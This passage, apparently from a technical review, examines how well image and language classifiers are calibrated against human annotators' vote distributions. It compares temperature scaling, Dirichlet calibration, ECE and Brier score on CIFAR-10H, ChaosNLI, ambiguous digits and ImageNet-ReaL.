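| Temperature scaling | One random vote per image | 1.45% | 0.81% |
| Temperature scaling | All votes | 1.51% | 0.85% |
| Dirichlet calibration | All votes | 1.25% | 0.72% |

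Dirichlet calibration recombines the ten raw scores using 110 parameters instead of one. With majority labels, the extra parameters slightly increased the error, so the choice of labels matters more here than the choice of method.

The vote-based methods change only what the fitting tries to match. Ordinary temperature scaling raises the probability of the majority label, so every 60–40 image pulls the temperature down, towards 100% confidence in cat. Fitting to all the votes instead minimizes

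−Σ p(c) ln f(c)

averaged over the images, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares. For ResNet-50, the fitted temperature rose from 2.03 to 3.18.

One vote per image is enough because only one number, the temperature, has to be fitted. Across many images that annotators split 60–40 between cat and dog, about 60% of the randomly drawn votes will be for cat and 40% for dog, which moves the temperature in the same direction as the full distributions would. But each vote has to come from a random annotator, not a majority or an expert. When all the votes for each image were used, a fairly small set of about 250 images was enough to bring the error below 2%.

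A simulation by Tao and colleagues shows that ordinary temperature scaling can make calibration worse. They created three clusters of points, two with clear labels and one with labels split 70–30. Fitting the temperature to majority labels reduced the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against labels drawn from the label distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. By nearly all standard tests, the change would have counted as an improvement.

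The results on CIFAR-10H are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. One is that the votes include accidental clicks. The average annotator disagrees with the most popular class about 4.5% of the time, and slips could plausibly account for a third of that. Part of the improvement therefore comes from making the models less sure about perfectly clear images, to match annotators who occasionally click on the wrong button. (Tao and colleagues put average agreement in CIFAR-10H at about 80%, which would leave much more room for real ambiguity, but the votes themselves give about 95%.)

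The other reason is that a method that doesn't use the annotators' votes did nearly as well on one of the classifiers. It mixes each majority label with a small probability for every class, and sets the amount from the model's average uncertainty. This reduced ECE to 1.57% for ResNet-50 and 2.37% for ViT-B/16. The method has no information about which images people disagreed on, so a low ECE against the votes mainly shows that the model's confidence is right on average. The amount of mixing matters a lot, though. With a fixed 10%, ResNet-50's ECE was 7.44%, worse than with ordinary temperature scaling.

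### Why the Brier score hardly moves

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) studied the same question and found that fitting the temperature to annotators' votes instead of ordinary labels helped only slightly on CIFAR-10H. For each of three ResNet classifiers, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary labels and another to the votes for half of the test images, then compared their Brier scores against the votes for the other half. The vote-fitted temperature lowered the score by 0.002 to 0.003, for example from 0.139 to 0.136 for ResNet-50.

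On ChaosNLI, the average improvement for three language models was 0.079, almost thirty times as large as on the images. That average includes one part of the dataset where the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time, and Dogah treats the results there with caution. On the other part, the average improvement was about 0.049, still far larger than on the images.

ECE can fall by two thirds while the Brier score barely changes, because ECE measures errors in confidence directly and the Brier score squares them, so small errors add little to it. If a model's top confidence is 4.3 points too high on every image and all the excess comes from one other class, the error adds 2 × 0.043², or 0.0037, to the Brier score. At 1.5 points, it adds 0.0005. The difference of about 0.003 is close to what Dogah found. In Tao and colleagues' own results for ResNet-50, fitting the temperature to the votes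 lowered the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.110.

With an error of 20 points, the same calculation gives 0.08. Errors of that size are common in the part of ChaosNLI that Baan and colleagues used, where the most popular answer gets only about 75% of the votes. In CIFAR-10H, they are possible only on a small minority of images. If the whole 0.003 improvement came from the 886 images with the highest entropy, those images would have improved by about 0.03, but we can't tell from the average over the full dataset whether this happened.

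Dogah attributes the difference to greater ambiguity in language. That may be part of it, but ChaosNLI's examples were chosen because an earlier group of five annotators had disagreed on them. Comparing it with all of CIFAR-10H is like comparing the hard group of one dataset with the whole of another. A fairer test would use only the contested images in CIFAR-10H.

### Digits that people agree and disagree on

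Pavlovic and colleagues did report their results separately for the two groups. They selected 5,530 images of digits, about half from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the rest from a set of artificially ambiguous digits. To get a range of difficulty, they trained a small network on each collection and chose images that it classified easily, consistently got wrong, or kept changing its predictions on. About six people judged each image, answering yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9.

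The researchers then trained small networks on three kinds of label: the original ones, the new majority labels, and the human label distributions. Comparing all three separates the benefit of correcting labels from the benefit of keeping the disagreement. For the MNIST images and LeNet, the strongest of the networks, the KL divergence from the human votes was:

| Training labels | Unanimous images | Disputed images |
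|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 2.214 |
| New majority | 0.175 | 1.661 |
| Human label distribution | 0.181 | 0.669 |

Using the human label distributions greatly improved calibration on images that annotators disagreed about, but made no meaningful difference on the rest. Averaging over both groups would have obscured this. Some of the improvement on disputed images comes from corrected labels, but most of it comes from using the share of votes each label received.

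The artificial digits came with soft labels generated by a model, which were a poor substitute for human votes. LeNet's KL divergence on disputed images was 1.612 after training on the generated labels and 0.479 after training on the human ones. Methods that estimate human disagreement from a model's own confidence may have the same problem.

The test sets were small, with 457 MNIST images and 373 artificial ones, and digits are much simpler than photographs. The researchers don't expect the same results to carry over automatically.

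### The best-calibrated model as a partner

Better calibration doesn't always make a model more useful to the person working with it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied a formula that combines a model's probabilities with one person's answer. For each class, the formula multiplies the model's probability by how often people give the same answer as that person when the class is correct, then rescales the results to add up to one.

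Suppose a model gives the blurry animal 60% cat and 40% dog, and a person looks at it and says "cat". People say "cat" for 90% of cats and 10% of dogs. The formula gives

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

This is correct if the person has separate information, such as a sharper copy of the photograph. But if the person saw the same blurry pixels, and 60% is already the best estimate anyone could make from them, the person's answer adds no information and the probability should stay at 60%. In that case the formula counts the same evidence twice. If the model is underconfident on its own, that can partly offset the double counting.

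The researchers varied one classifier's calibration on ImageNet-16H by changing its temperature, and combined its predictions with answers drawn from the dataset's annotators. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions by accuracy, ECE or the probability given to the correct label. They report a similar pattern on CIFAR-10H, although there they first flattened the votes to imitate a less reliable person.

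They also simulated partners for a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The best-calibrated model was the best partner when the simulated partner had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, which the model didn't have, but generally not when both relied on the photograph.

These results concern a formula, and nobody in the experiments worked with a model. Nalisnick and colleagues do cite an earlier user study in which people tended to make better decisions when the confidence they saw was deliberately too high or too low. For hard images, what matters in practice is whether the person has information the model lacks, and a second look at the same 32 by 32 pixels probably won't provide much.

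### Opposite errors that cancel out

Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping the images: within each group, the model's probabilities have to match the average frequency of each label. A model can pass this test for one grouping and fail it for another. ECE groups images by confidence, so it can miss large errors in the easy and hard groups. Take an invented model that is 95% confident about everything:

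| | Images | Confidence | Share of votes matching the prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy group | 9,000 | 95% | 99% | 4 points too low |
| Hard group | 1,000 | 95% | 59% | 36 points too high |
| All images | 10,000 | 95% | 95% | None |

All the predictions fall in the same bin and the errors cancel exactly, so the ECE is zero even though the model is badly overconfident on a tenth of the images. Errors cancel most easily when a model gives easy and hard images similar confidence, which is when its confidence is least informative. Temperature scaling can't correct this miscalibration, because raising the temperature would improve calibration on the hard images but worsen it on the easy ones.

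There is some evidence that models stay confident even where annotators disagree. In *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), a model trained on single labels was highly confident about language examples with and without annotator disagreement, and only somewhat less so where people disagreed. On CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues sorted the test images by entropy and found that the gap between a temperature-scaled model's confidence and the vote share grew as people disagreed more. This is partly arithmetic, because if confidence stays near 99%, the gap has to widen as the majority's share falls.

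ECE is unreliable for small groups, so calculating it separately for easy and hard images can be misleading. If 400 hard images fall evenly into 15 bins, each bin has about 27. At 80% accuracy, chance alone moves a bin's accuracy by about 6 points on average, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 6%. On 9,600 easy images at 97% accuracy, its ECE would be only about 0.5%, so the model would look much worse calibrated on the hard images even though it was perfectly calibrated on both groups.

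Using fewer bins would help, as would repeatedly drawing 400 easy images and comparing against their average ECE. The Brier score and KL divergence don't use bins. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), which compares ways of training on CIFAR-10H's votes, uses measures of this kind for its main results and reports them for all the evaluation images and separately for those with high disagreement. Splitting each image's votes, with some used for grouping and the others for scoring, also matters here.

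### Calibration by group on ImageNet-ReaL

Much less is known about ImageNet-ReaL. The 2026 calibration studies described here used CIFAR-10H or other datasets, and Tran and colleagues' results for ImageNet ReaL-H are averages that include the unreviewed images.

A model can be underconfident on the unreviewed images and overconfident on the reviewed ones even if human disagreement has no effect on its calibration. The six models that proposed labels for ReaL are right on every unreviewed image by the original labels, so any confidence below 100% on those images counts as underconfidence. If one of the six had an average confidence equal to its overall accuracy, it would have to be overconfident on the reviewed images to offset that underconfidence.

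When an image contains several objects, a model may divide its probability equally between two labels, such as "desk" and "monitor". If ReaL accepts both, the model's top prediction is right but its confidence is only 50%, so it looks 50 points underconfident. A model that is 99% sure about a blurry animal is overconfident. If the hard group includes both kinds of image, these large errors can cancel out in the group's average.

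A workable approach would be to compare the model's confidence with the share of annotators who said yes to its predicted label, using only the reviewed images with one clear object. Five answers are too few to estimate this share precisely for one image, but a bin of 500 images would have 2,500. The main obstacle is that annotators judged only the shortlisted labels, so a newer model's prediction may have no answers. Leaving out those predictions would probably make the model look better calibrated than it is, since many of them are likely to be wrong.
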